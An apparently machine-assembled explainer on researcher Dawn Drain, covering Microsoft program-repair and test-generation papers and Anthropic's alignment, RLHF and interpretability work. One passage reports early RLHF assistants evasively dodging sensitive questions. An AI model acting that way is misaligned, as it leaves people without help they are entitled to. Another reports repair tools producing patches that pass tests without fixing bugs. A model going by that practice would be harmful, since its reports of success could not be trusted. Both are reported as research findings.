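# Dawn Drain: from code-generation research at Microsoft to Anthropic

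## Who is Dawn Drain, and what does the public record show?

Dawn Drain is a machine-learning researcher who worked at Microsoft, training language models to write, test and repair computer programs, before moving to Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was then in its first year. Drain trained models on code there and co-authored papers on how to make language models behave as people intend and how they work internally.

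Drain's earliest dated paper is *Unit Test Case Generation with Transformers and Focal Context*, which Michele Tufano, Drain and three co-authors submitted on 11 September 2020. It presents AthenaTest, a system that learns from human-written tests to write tests for new code. Nine more Microsoft papers came out by September 2021. Drain's first Anthropic paper followed in December 2021, then ten more in 2022 and another in February 2023. The later records are patents on the Microsoft work, the newest from October 2025.

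### Some basic concepts

Nearly all of Drain's papers concern transformers, the neural-network design behind modern language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Some transformers continue a text one token at a time. Others turn one sequence into another, which suits program repair because the model can take a faulty function and write a corrected one.

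Engineers usually pretrain such a model on a very large, general dataset, then finetune it on a smaller dataset for a particular task. *Exploring and Evaluating Personalized Models for Code Generation* (Zlotchevski, Clement and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a question-answering model, which first learns from Wikipedia and news articles and then from questions paired with their answers.

A code model is a language model trained mainly on source code, during either pretraining or finetuning. Anthropic's early code models started as general language models. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) on 400 billion tokens, about a tenth of them Python code. They then finetuned some of these models on Python alone.

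As a working definition, the same paper calls an AI "aligned", meaning that it behaves as people want, if it is helpful, honest and harmless. One way to train for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People pick the better of two responses from a model. A second model, the preference model, learns from many such choices to score responses. The first model then generates new responses, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds that score highly.

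Interpretability, a separate line of research, studies the internal computations that produce a model's output. Anthropic says its interpretability team's mission is to understand how large language models work internally, as a foundation for safety.

### When Drain moved to Anthropic

The best evidence for when Drain moved from Microsoft to Anthropic is the employer listed on each paper. *DeepDebug*, a May 2021 paper on repairing Python programs (Drain, Clement and colleagues, 2021), lists Drain and every co-author at Microsoft Cloud and AI. *Generating Bug-Fixes Using Pretrained Transformers* (Drain, Wu and colleagues, 2021) was scheduled for a symposium on machine programming, and the programme for 21 June still listed Drain at Microsoft. *Distilling Transformers for Neural Cross-Domain Search* (Clement, Wu and colleagues, 2021), a preprint from August, gives Microsoft's street address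 for all four authors, including Drain. In December 2021, Askell and colleagues' paper listed Drain under the single heading "Anthropic".

Taken at face value, that puts the move between August and December 2021. But Drain could have left Microsoft before August, because researchers often list the employer they had when they did the work, and can take weeks or months to post a finished paper. December is probably too late, since Drain trained the code models for the December paper and ran experiments on them, which would have taken more than a few days. A start in the summer or early autumn of 2021 would fit this evidence, though this is an inference.

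The affiliation listed on a paper can also be newer than the work. Tufano, Drain and two Microsoft colleagues posted a paper on generating assert statements (the lines in a test that check a result) in September 2020, when Drain was at Microsoft. The conference version, *Generating Accurate Assert Statements for Unit Test Cases using Pretrained Transformers* (Tufano, Drain and colleagues, 2022), lists Drain at Anthropic in San Francisco. An August 2022 paper by Zlotchevski and colleagues also lists Drain at Anthropic, though it builds directly on AthenaTest and its other authors were at Microsoft or McGill University. Neither 2022 publication is evidence that Anthropic was working on Java unit tests, because Drain had changed jobs before they came out.

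Dawn Drain's profile on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, doesn't settle the date because it lists no dates or employer. The only paper on it is the one with Zlotchevski. The affiliations seem to be the most exact public evidence.

### The publication record

The fullest list of Drain's publications is the page *Dawn Drain* in dblp, a large computer-science bibliography. Its editors last updated the page on 4 June 2024. It has 32 entries, but nine are conference versions of work that also appears as a preprint, so it covers 23 distinct works. The bibliography site CSAuthors lists the same 23 titles on its own page, *Dawn Drain*, although the header there gives the count as "at least 25".

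Sorted by the company that the work came from, and by the year in which each paper first appeared, the 23 fall out like this:

| Year | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4 | 0 |
| 2021 | 6 | 1 |
| 2022 | 1 | 10 |
| 2023 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

Both sites still give Drain's affiliation as "Microsoft, USA", even though the larger share of the papers now comes from Anthropic. A reader who trusted that label would mistake *Constitutional AI*, one of Anthropic's best-known papers, for a Microsoft paper. CSAuthors lists the assert-statement paper under 2022, the year of the conference, although the authors first posted it in 2020. A reader who assumed the listed years showed when the work was done would conclude that Drain was still doing Microsoft's testing research a year after leaving.

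Both sites index conference papers and preprints, but Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish some of their work only on their own website, Transformer Circuits. The count of 23 is therefore a minimum, because it omits any paper of Drain's that appears only there.

Narrower indexes list far fewer papers. The ACL Anthology, which covers computational linguistics, lists three on its *Dawn Drain* page, one each from 2020, 2021 and 2023. Rankless' *Dawn Drain* page, an automated profile that draws on the OpenAlex database, also lists three, with 58 citations in total. That is less than a seventh of the known output, and the profile has no warning that the list is incomplete.

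### What Drain has done since 2023

The newest paper in dblp's list is *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, a preprint from February 2023. A conference version of an earlier Anthropic paper came out later that year. No later public page seems to give Drain's job, at Anthropic or anywhere else.

Patent Leaderboard's *DAWN DRAIN* lists 11 US patents that name Drain as an inventor and Microsoft as the company, granted between 6 December 2022 and 21 October 2025. All 11 were granted after Drain moved to Anthropic, so the dates could easily mislead a casual reader into thinking that Drain went back to Microsoft or never left.

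Patents are slow to appear, however. Microsoft applied to patent a unit-test generator by Drain, Sundaresan and colleagues on 27 October 2020, six weeks after the AthenaTest preprint, and the patent was granted on 6 February 2024. The European Patent Office's *AUTOMATED PROGRAM REPAIR USING STACK TRACES AND BACK TRANSLATIONS* (2023) lists 1 February and 25 March 2021 as its earliest priority dates, which mark when an applicant first claimed an invention. Microsoft had therefore filed before Drain and colleagues posted *DeepDebug* that May, but the European publication is from December 2023. The count of 11 patents also slightly overstates the number of inventions, because the patents share only six titles. Companies often file follow-up applications on the same invention, and each resulting patent names the original inventors.

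So the 2025 patent is evidence about 2020 and 2021. It has no bearing on where Drain works now.

The public record does not show whether Drain still works at Anthropic. The lack of recent papers is not evidence of a departure, because many people at AI companies build training systems or products and rarely publish. In addition, dblp's page is more than two years old and was never complete.

### How much a name on a paper proves

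Drain's role is fairly easy to judge in nine of the 11 Microsoft papers, which have eight authors or fewer. Drain is the first author of three and the second author of four, and in software research the first author has usually done the largest part of the work. Drain was also the corresponding author on *DeepDebug*, the person who handles readers' questions about the paper. The other two papers are large collaborations with 18 and 22 authors, and Drain's place in the middle of those lists is evidence of little beyond some involvement.

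The 12 Anthropic papers that list Drain have between 16 and 63 authors, and Drain is never first. Much of the order is alphabetical. *Constitutional AI* lists its sixth through forty-third authors by first name, which puts Drain fifteenth of 51, between Danny Hernandez and Deep Ganguli.

Drain is listed fifth on two Anthropic papers from 2022, but the position is more informative on one than on the other. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, the four surnames after the lead author are in alphabetical order (Brown, Conerly, DasSarma, Drain), which explains Drain's place. The opening names of *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* are not in alphabetical order by surname or first name, so being fifth out of 36 hints that Drain did more than most of the people listed, though it doesn't show what the work was.

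Some papers mark their main contributors, which is better evidence. The paper by Askell and colleagues has 22 authors. Six of them, including Drain, have an asterisk for "Core Research Contributors", and three have a dagger for "Core Infrastructure Contributors". These nine are listed first, in alphabetical order, so Drain's fourth place doesn't show how much Drain contributed compared with the other eight.

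The strongest evidence is a paper's contribution statement, which lists who did what. The team wrote that "Dawn Drain trained the code models and helped Anna with code evaluations", referring to Anna Chen, another core contributor. They also credited Drain with experiments on alignment taxes, meaning any loss of ability that comes from making a model behave as intended. The wording gives Drain the main responsibility for the code models and leaves the evaluations with Chen. The statement is the team's own short account and gives no hours or percentages, but it is specific, and the people it describes could have objected if it was wrong.

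According to the statement, Jared Kaplan, who led the project, wrote the paper with Yuntao Bai, Chen, Amanda Askell, Ganguli and Ben Mann, and everyone at Anthropic commented on it. Drain is the only one of the six core research contributors not named as a writer. The paper's introduction argues that researchers should try to solve alignment directly with large language models instead of working on peripheral problems. Drain is listed as an author alongside 21 other people, but it would be a mistake to quote that argument as Drain's own.

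## What did Drain work on at Microsoft?

Drain trained transformers to fix bugs, write tests and fill in functions from a short description. Drain's role is clearest in program repair, where Drain was first author of two papers in 2021. The April paper covers Java and the May paper covers Python, but both systems are called DeepDebug.

The results in these papers are now dated. DeepDebug rewrote one function at a time, while today's coding models can work across a whole project. The methods are still worth understanding, especially the Python paper's idea of training one model to write bugs so that another could learn to fix them.

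### Learning Java fixes from developers

Early repair tools deleted, inserted or swapped pieces of a program until it passed its tests, but a program can pass its tests and still have the bug. Drain and colleagues recount an example in the Java paper. GenProg was an influential tool from 2012, and its creators reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs. Three years later, other researchers found that 53 of the 55 patches got the program through its tests without fixing the bug. Most of them just deleted code, which can make a test for a crash pass by removing the code that crashes.

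For Java, Drain and co-authors used a stricter criterion, requiring the model's first attempt to match the original developer's fix token for token. Their examples came from *Patches in the Wild*, a public dataset mined from the code-hosting site GitHub. Its creators had searched for commits (saved changes to a project) with words like "bug" or "fix" in the message, then extracted each changed method as it was before and after the commit. The test set has 12,380 methods, none longer than 100 tokens.

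For a buggy method *b* and its correction *c*, training adjusts the model to increase log P(*c* | *b*), the log of the probability it gives to the whole correction. The dataset had only about 50,000 training examples for the shorter methods and a similar number for the longer ones, which is very little for a model with 400 million parameters. Drain and co-authors therefore pretrained the model before finetuning it on these fixes.

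The team downloaded 67,000 public Java projects, containing 1.3 billion lines of code, and pretrained the model on them with span masking, which hides short runs of text, here three tokens at a time, and trains the model to fill them in. This needs no human labels, because the original code supplies the answers. They hid 30% of all tokens, a larger share than usual, because they considered code more predictable than English. Pretraining took a week on 16 graphics processors.

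They also tried starting from BART, a Facebook model already pretrained on 160 gigabytes of English text. English is relevant to Java because programmers choose meaningful names. A function called `getMinElement`, for example, is fairly clear even to someone who can't program.

Adding together the paper's results for shorter and longer methods gives these totals:

| Pretraining | Exact fixes | Only deleted code | Other fixes |
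|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,049 | 649 | 400 |
| Java only | 1,392 | 964 | 428 |
| English only | 1,415 | 887 | 528 |
| English, then Java | 1,839 | 1,219 | 620 |

The best version fixed 14.9% of the methods, up from 8.5% with no pretraining. Pretraining on English alone worked slightly better than pretraining on Java alone, but the comparison isn't fair because BART's English pretraining used about 25 times as much computing power.

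The best earlier system listed in the paper found 1,557 fixes, with only 250,000 parameters. The list omits *GraphCodeBERT* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2020), which had reported accuracies of 17.3% on the shorter methods and 9.1% on the longer ones, or about 1,605 fixes if it used the same test set. The omission is odd, since Drain was one of GraphCodeBERT's 18 authors. DeepDebug still found many more fixes than either system.

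### Why the deletions matter

About two-thirds of the best model's fixes only deleted code. These fixes were correct, since the developer had made exactly the same deletions. But they required no new code, so the total overstates how well the model fixes bugs by writing code. Drain and colleagues therefore counted deletions separately.

Pretraining increased the number of fixes that weren't deletions, but by less than the overall totals suggest. Pretraining on Java alone added 343 fixes, of which 315 were deletions and only 28 were not. Pretraining on English alone added 128 fixes that weren't deletions, and pretraining on both added 220, most of them in the longer methods.

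The paper's abstract also reports that DeepDebug made 75% more non-deletion fixes than the previous best system. This comparison, 361 fixes to 207, covers only methods of fewer than 50 tokens. Drain and co-authors got the 207 by rerunning the earlier system, and their rerun produced slightly fewer total fixes than its creators had published. A transformer without pretraining had already made 328 non-deletion fixes on these methods, so most of the lead probably came from using a much larger model on raw code.

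Earlier researchers had often replaced the names in a program with placeholders such as `VARIABLE_1`, which simplified the text and helped small models. The larger transformers did better with raw code, which kept the real names. DeepDebug, for example, corrected a function called `backward` that was counting up when it should have been counting down.

Many of the remaining bugs were impossible to fix from the method's code alone. In one example from the paper, a `pop` function removes an item from a list and then lowers an index by one. The correct lower limit for the index could be zero or minus one, depending on code elsewhere in the class. A good programmer would look at that code or run a test, but the Java model could do neither.

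### Training a model to write bugs

The Python paper supplied much of this missing information. It also dealt with a shortage of training data. GitHub has an enormous amount of working code but far fewer clean examples of a bug paired with its fix.

Drain and colleagues borrowed a solution, called backtranslation, from machine translation. Someone building a French-to-English translation model may have far more English text than paired sentences. They can train a second model to translate English into French, run it on the spare English text, and add the resulting pairs to the training data. For DeepDebug, the second model turned working code into buggy code, and the resulting pairs were used to train the model that fixed bugs.

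The team started with the commit histories of 100,000 Python projects and kept every commit with the word "fix" in its message, about a fifth of the total. After removing trivial changes such as edits to comments, they had 1.1 million edited methods. They used these edits to train one model to fix faulty code and a second to turn fixed code back into faulty code.

One of its bugs is in a function called `get_key`, which receives a dictionary of optional settings named `kwargs`. The original code uses `kwargs.pop` to look up a setting called `force` and remove it from the dictionary, then passes the remaining settings to another function. The bug-writing model changed `kwargs.pop` to `kwargs.get`, which looks up the setting but leaves it in the dictionary. The other function therefore receives `force`, which it may not accept.

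This mistake is realistic because the two commands look alike, the faulty line is valid Python, and `kwargs.get` appears correctly on the next line. Previous researchers had mostly made artificial bugs with hand-written rules, often covering five or fewer types of error. The model's bugs were more varied, and included a deleted `break` statement, reversed comparisons and functions that raised the wrong kind of error.

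The model's bugs often referred to variables that didn't exist, and some of its edits made no practical difference to the program. It also wrote too few typos and syntax errors, because developers usually catch those before they commit their code. It stopped writing too early in about a fifth of samples. The team filtered out 90% of the bugs with syntax errors but couldn't remove every unrealistic example.

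They applied the bug-writing model to 1.3 million functions, often making several faulty versions of each, to produce 18 million bug-fix pairs. They then trained the repair model on these pairs. It had 406 million parameters and, like the best Java model, had started from BART and been pretrained further on code.

### Adding the rest of the file and the error report

The team next showed the model more than the faulty function. The model could take in only 1,024 tokens of code, often too few for a whole file, so the team built what they called a code skeleton. It always begins with the faulty function and fills the remaining space with other parts of the file in order of priority: the definition of the class that contains the function, then imported libraries, then the class's description and attributes. The names and inputs of other functions come before their full code because they take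 up less room and often contain the information needed for the fix.

Adding skeletons cut the model's cross-entropy loss on artificial bugs by 25%, from 0.409 to 0.306. (This loss is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the correct fix.) On developers' real commits, however, adding skeletons raised the same model's loss by about 10%, so progress on artificial bugs may not carry over to real ones. Drain and colleagues suggest that the loss rose because a real commit often changes several functions at once.

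Finally, they added information from failed tests. They compared a model without this information to a programmer "staring at a piece of code for a few seconds" before writing down an answer. When a Python test fails, the testing tool Pytest prints a stack trace, which lists the function calls that led to the error. It can also print each variable's value at that moment. In the `get_key` example, an error about an unexpected setting called `force` would be a strong clue.

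To get traces for training, the team ran the tests in thousands of projects and collected passing tests from 10,000 of them. They inserted artificial bugs into the functions that these tests covered, then ran the tests again. They discarded any function that still passed, since the change might not have been a bug. They finetuned the repair model on the rest, with up to 896 tokens of trace attached to each.

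### How well did the Python system work?

QuixBugs is the most useful test because Drain's team didn't write it. It contains forty classic algorithms in both Python and Java, each with a one-line bug. It began as a challenge for human programmers, who had one minute per bug. Drain and colleagues gave their model about the same time, enough to generate and test 100 possible patches. They used the version trained on the 18 million pairs, without stack traces.

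It fixed 21 of the 40 bugs and had one false positive, a patch that passes the tests but is wrong. The paper gives 13 fixes and seven false positives for *CoCoNuT*, a 2020 system that combines several neural models. CoCoNuT had easier conditions, with up to six hours per bug and the faulty line already marked.

That is a strong result, but CoCoNuT was tested in several programming languages, and the DeepDebug paper doesn't specify whether the 13 fixes were in Java or Python. If they were in Java, the results aren't fully comparable. The algorithms are also textbook material, so the 200,000 public projects used for pretraining probably include correct versions of many of them. The model may therefore have done better here than it would on unfamiliar code.

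The team also built a larger test of 523 bugs from 100 projects:

| | Without traces | With traces |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed on the first attempt | 357 (68%) | 393 (75%) |
| Fixed within ten attempts | 472 (90%) | 509 (97%) |

These numbers are much less impressive than they look, because all 523 bugs came from a bug-writing model and were the same kind of bug that DeepDebug had trained on. The team tested DeepDebug on projects it hadn't trained on, which rules out simple copying, but real bugs could still be quite different.

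The test also gave the model the faulty function, although finding that function is often the hardest part of debugging. For practical use, the team had a simple rule for finding it, which was to check the developer's own code in the stack trace, starting with the most recent calls. The 523-bug results don't measure how well this rule worked.

The table also does not isolate the benefit of the traces. The model that used them had extra training on bugs in tested functions, the same kind of bugs as in the benchmark, and some of the improvement from 68% to 75% may come from that training.

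The two papers don't show that DeepDebug improved from 15% to 75% in a month. The Java model had to reproduce a developer's exact edit to real code on its first attempt, so a good alternative would count as a failure. On QuixBugs, only 13 of DeepDebug's 21 correct fixes were identical to the reference answer, so exact matching would have rejected the other eight. As measures of useful repairs, the Java score is probably too low and the 523-bug score is probably too high.

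Later researchers continued with the same approach. *MUFIN* (2023), a paper on improving repair models with backtranslation, cites DeepDebug.

### Drain's other Microsoft papers

Several of the other papers share DeepDebug's main elements. *PyMT5* (Clement, Timcheck and colleagues, 2020) describes a model trained to write Python functions from descriptions, and descriptions from functions. The model learned from 26 million functions, fewer than a third of which had descriptions. On a public test set, 92.1% of the functions it wrote were valid Python, though valid code can still do the wrong thing. The Python version of DeepDebug started from the same pretrained model.

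*Unit Test Case Generation with Transformers and Focal Context* presents AthenaTest, a system that learned from 780,000 tests written by developers. Given 30 attempts per method on five Java projects, it produced about 25,000 passing tests, which covered 43.7% of the methods. Surveyed developers strongly preferred its tests to those of EvoSuite, an established tool whose output can be hard to read. Along with each method, AthenaTest received details of the surrounding class, an early version of the idea behind code skeletons.

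In the companion paper on assert statements, Tufano and colleagues' model reproduced the developer's exact statement on the first attempt in 62% of cases, compared with 26% for the previous system. English pretraining was again surprisingly useful, raising accuracy from 38% to 61% on its own, slightly more than pretraining on Java code did.

GraphCodeBERT adds a map of where each variable's value comes from, so the model doesn't have to infer everything from the order of the tokens. *CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark of ten tasks and 14 datasets for comparing code models on the same problems. One task is repairing Java bugs.

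Drain was also first author of *Generating Code with the Help of Retrieved Template Functions and Stack Overflow* (Drain, Hu and colleagues, 2021), which argued that code models were artificially handicapped by working without the existing code and online answers that programmers constantly consult. The team's system used a function's description to search for similar functions, then gave these to the model as templates. This improved BLEU, a measure of how closely the output overlaps with the real function, by 44%. Answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, improved it by only 6%. The team had first tried all of the site's Python questions, but found that very few of the answers were relevant.

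In a related paper, Clement and colleagues transferred the abilities of a large translation model to a smaller one that could search code with less computation.

*Long-Range Modeling of Source Code Files with eWASH* (Clement, Liu and colleagues, 2021) applied the skeleton idea to code completion. The method also fills the model's limited space with the most important parts of a file first. In one test, it raised the share of exactly correct five-token completions from 46.3% to 62.4%.

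In the last Microsoft paper to be published, Zlotchevski and colleagues adapted AthenaTest to individual software projects. Projects use very different vocabularies. In a sample of 930, a typical project shared only 13% of its distinct words with another. The researchers compared four ways of adapting the model on 20 projects, and all four improved its performance. One method, prefix tuning, left the original model unchanged and trained about 10 million extra parameters for each project, instead of all 406 million. A company could then keep one large model and store only the extra parameters for each customer.

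## What did Drain do on Anthropic's alignment and interpretability papers?

Drain's best-documented work at Anthropic was on code. Drain trained the company's early code models, then used them to test whether making a model better behaved also makes it worse at programming. During 2022, Drain helped build the software Anthropic used for reinforcement learning. Drain's name is also on five interpretability papers, but there is much less evidence of what Drain did on them.

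### Training the code models

Askell and colleagues worked with models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Drain made the code models by training the pretrained models on another 100 billion tokens of Python. The dataset had about 45 billion distinct tokens, so the models went through it a little more than twice.

The largest model had almost 130 times as many parameters as DeepDebug and could take in 8,192 tokens instead of 1,024. Unlike DeepDebug, it could also follow a conversation. That let the team ask how trying to make a model a helpful, honest and harmless assistant affects its coding.

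### Does good behaviour make a model worse at coding?

Researchers care about the size of the alignment tax because companies have a reason to skip alignment training if it makes a product less capable.

The team started with the simplest method, a prompt. Catherine Olsson and Jared Kaplan wrote 14 fictional conversations, totaling 4,600 words, in which an AI assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. A language model given these conversations before a new question tends to answer in the same manner, although the model itself has not changed.

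Drain compared the code models with and without this prompt on two sets of Python problems, HumanEval and QuixBugs. In HumanEval, the model completes a function from its first line and a description of what it should do, and tests check the result. Drain had used QuixBugs at Microsoft to test program repair, but this time the models had to write each algorithm from scratch.

On both sets, the prompt made the smaller models worse, probably because its thousands of words of chat confused them. But the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better with it.

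The bonus is less convincing than the absence of a tax, because the team changed two things at once. Whenever they used the prompt, they also rewrote the problem as a conversation. In it, a user asks for help with a function, and the assistant hands over the code with the words "I've tested this function myself so I know that it's correct". The models without the prompt got no such sentence. A language model writes whatever is likely to come next, and code that follows a promise like that is probably better than average. So the promise may have caused some of the improvement, and not the 14 conversations. (It was also untrue, which is a little awkward in an experiment on honest assistants.)

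A prompt is a very light intervention, and Askell and colleagues warned that stronger ones might still reduce performance. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt did lower scores slightly, by about the same amount for large and small models. Changing the formatting of the passages affected scores far more than the prompt did.

### Teaching a model to recognise correct code

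Drain also helped with a second coding experiment, which Anna Chen ran. It compared two ways of teaching a model good behaviour: imitation learning, which trains the model to imitate only good examples, and preference modelling, which trains it on pairs of good and bad examples. Preference modelling needs more data and work, so the team wanted to know when it was worth using.

Drain helped collect about 500,000 Python functions from public GitHub projects for a dataset called Code Correctness, with some assistance from Ben Mann, Andy Jones and Tom Henighan. A function qualified only if its project's tests ran at least half of its lines. Drain's team at Microsoft had already collected tested functions for DeepDebug.

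The researchers kept only the first line and description of each function. Each code model with up to 13 billion parameters then wrote eight new versions, which the researchers used the tests to sort into correct and incorrect. They didn't use the human originals as correct examples, because a model might then have learned to tell human code from machine code instead of correct code from incorrect code.

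For each pair, the preference model gave a score *g* to the good version and *b* to the bad one. Training reduced log(1 + e^(*b* − *g*)), which is close to zero when the good version scores much higher and grows when the bad version scores higher.

To test the two methods, the team had code models write 100 versions of each function in a separate test set. The preference model ranked the versions by score, and the imitation model ranked them by the probability it assigned to each. The top-ranked version was correct about equally often with both methods.

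The preference model's top choice also sometimes got worse when there were more versions to choose from. A bigger pool contains more correct functions, but also more incorrect ones that the model rates too highly.

Preference modelling did much better than imitation on tasks where quality is a matter of degree, such as judging summaries. On these tasks, imitation requires either training on only the very best examples, which leaves little data, or training the model to copy mediocre ones. Code that passes or fails its tests doesn't present this problem.

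Drain's code models may partly explain the tie. Other researchers had recently found that training a model to check answers did help with maths problems, but they had only thousands of problems to train on. Anthropic's models had been trained on millions of Python files, which gave imitation a much stronger starting point. The result may not apply to subjects where a model has had less training.

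### Adding human feedback

Four months later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) applied RLHF, a stronger intervention that changes the model itself, to the same kind of model. According to the paper's contribution statement, Drain trained the underlying code models and worked on the coding evaluations with Saurav Kadavath. Kadavath ran the RLHF training on the code models, with support from Yuntao Bai.

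Crowdworkers supplied the feedback. Nobody had asked them to test the models' coding, and most probably knew little about it. The feedback therefore contained almost no code, so a code model's programming ability was a good test of whether training on ordinary conversation damages unrelated skills.

As with the prompt, RLHF generally made the smaller code models worse on HumanEval and the larger ones better. The team left out the 3-billion-parameter model because they couldn't get its training to run stably.

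The researchers also checked whether RLHF made the model worse when it could try many times. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers less varied, which might hurt it over many attempts even if its first attempt improves. For the largest model, they measured the chance that at least one of *k* attempts would pass, with *k* from 1 to 100. They tried ten settings for how randomly the model chose its words and used the best one in each case. The RLHF version did better for every *k*.

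The gains were modest, though. A plain code model did slightly better than the RLHF model if its prompt included a couple of coding examples, so RLHF probably hadn't taught the model anything new about programming. Bai and colleagues suggest that it had become better at following instructions in general. They also tried putting buggy code in the prompt, which usually leads a model to write worse code, and found that RLHF didn't make the models less prone to this. The team thought a fully aligned model would do its best to write correct code anyway.

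The paper's answer to whether alignment training harms a large model's abilities is "an almost-categorical no". This finding was not universal, since the team behind InstructGPT, a similar OpenAI project, had mixed ordinary pretraining text into their reinforcement learning to stop benchmark scores from falling. Anthropic's own models also had a different drawback. Crowdworkers who judged only helpfulness preferred models trained purely to be helpful over those also trained to be harmless.

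In 2021 and 2022, a prompt and a first version of RLHF did little or no harm to the coding ability of models with 13 billion or 52 billion parameters. Neither experiment can show whether the harm is still negligible in today's models, which go through much heavier training.

### From code models to reinforcement learning

The RLHF models were less helpful partly because they often dodged sensitive questions. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers as harmless, and a model could get stuck giving them for the rest of a conversation. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this in *Constitutional AI* by replacing human judgements about harm with a short list of written principles.

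Their method has two stages. First, a model trained only to be helpful responds to a harmful request, such as one for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticises its response using one of the principles and revises it. The team finetunes a model on these revised responses. In the second stage, this finetuned model writes two responses to each harmful request, and a model picks the one that better fits a principle. The team trains a preference model on these choices and on human judgements about helpfulness, then uses its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning.

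The resulting assistant was less harmful than the earlier ones at the same level of helpfulness, and it was almost never evasive. But the comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the team told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, while the older kind of model had learned from ratings that rewarded evasion.

Drain worked on the software for the second stage. According to the contribution statement, Jones and Kamal Ndousse built the core reinforcement-learning infrastructure "in collaboration with Shauna Kravec and Dawn Drain". It runs the same cycle of generating, scoring and adjusting as in RLHF, which is hard to engineer for a model with 52 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues had reported in April that they had little experience with reinforcement learning on large language models and had trouble keeping it stable.

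The April statement also says that Jones and Ndousse built the infrastructure, and credits Kravec, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown with other work on the reinforcement-learning systems. It credits Drain only for work on code. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Drain's work shifted towards reinforcement learning between April and December 2022. *Constitutional AI* has no coding experiments, so there was no reason for its statement to mention code models, even if Drain was still training them. Drain may also have done some reinforcement-learning work before April that the team considered too minor to list.

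Drain co-wrote six other papers on how language models behave, all from 2022 or early 2023. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* argues that overall performance improves smoothly as models grow, while particular abilities can appear without warning. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* found that large models can often judge whether their own answers are right. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* covers attempts to provoke models into harmful responses. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, people who consulted an unreliable chatbot did better on hard questions than either did alone. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* used language models to write tests of model behavior. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* found that large enough models gave less biased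 answers when asked to.

### The interpretability papers

The contribution statements in two of the five interpretability papers give Drain no specific credit. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) names the people who developed the theory, analysed the models, built the tools and wrote the text, and Drain isn't among them. At most, Drain is included in general acknowledgements, such as one to most of Anthropic's technical staff for work on the system that trains the models. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) has a similar statement.

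*A Mathematical Framework* came out in December 2021, the same month as Askell and colleagues' paper. Its 25 authors include all 22 from that paper. Anthropic was then a very small company and seems to have put most of its researchers and engineers on both papers, which helps explain why Drain is listed. dblp's list omits *A Mathematical Framework* and *Softmax Linear Units*, which bring Drain's known Anthropic papers from 12 to 14.

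*A Mathematical Framework* is an attempt to work out, step by step, what a transformer computes. The team studied tiny models with one or two layers of attention, the part of a transformer that moves information from one token to another. In the two-layer models they found "induction heads", which continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Dawn Drain" has already appeared and the model reaches "Dawn" again, an induction head finds what came after "Dawn" last time and makes "Drain" a more likely next word. The models had no MLP layers, the other main type of layer, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues called this omission a major weakness.

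*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) extended the same idea to larger models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to better predict what comes later. The researchers found that this ability improves abruptly early in training, at the same time as induction heads form. They had good evidence that the heads cause the improvement in small models, but their evidence for large models was mainly that the two changes coincided.

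*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) examines the effects of repeating a small part of the training data many times. When the team repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed only as well as one half its size. The repetition especially damaged the model's ability to copy text and its induction heads, perhaps because the model had started memorising instead of learning general patterns.

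*Softmax Linear Units* dealt with the MLP layers, which are made up of units called neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. The team changed the formula for a neuron's output so that strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones. For example, four neurons with inputs of 4, 1, 4 and 1 would give outputs of about 2, 0, 2 and 0. The share of neurons that a person could quickly explain rose from 35% to 60%, although the gain was smaller in the largest models.

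On its own, this change made a model perform like one 30–50% smaller. The researchers fixed this by adding a step that rescales the outputs, but suspected that the step also let information stay hidden in weakly active neurons. If so, someone who looked only at the neurons that were easy to interpret could wrongly think they understood the whole model.

The likely reason for such hiding is superposition, the subject of *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). The author list doesn't mark Drain as a core contributor. The team trained very small networks to store five features (properties of the input) in only two dimensions. When all the features were usually active, a network stored the two most important ones and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five,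 arranged as a pentagon. The features interfere with one another a little, but the network can tolerate that if they are rarely active together.

New mathematical work still builds on this paper. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified version of its model, in which each feature is either on or off, and proves when it is possible to tell exactly which features are on. Suppose *d* neurons store a much larger number of features, *n*. If the active features are random, it is almost always possible to identify up to roughly *d*/log *n* of them at once. The limit for guaranteeing this for every possible combination is closer to the square root of *d* in the best-behaved arrangements, or about 100 features for 10,000 neurons, give or take a constant factor.

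## What has Drain said in public about making language models safer?

Drain has said very little in public about making language models safer. The main source is a technical comment on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. It has four suggestions for training a language model not to write violent stories. An account named Dawn Drain left it under Buck Shlegeris's *Redwood Research's current project* (21 September 2021), a post about work at Redwood, an alignment research nonprofit. The comment seems to have received no replies.

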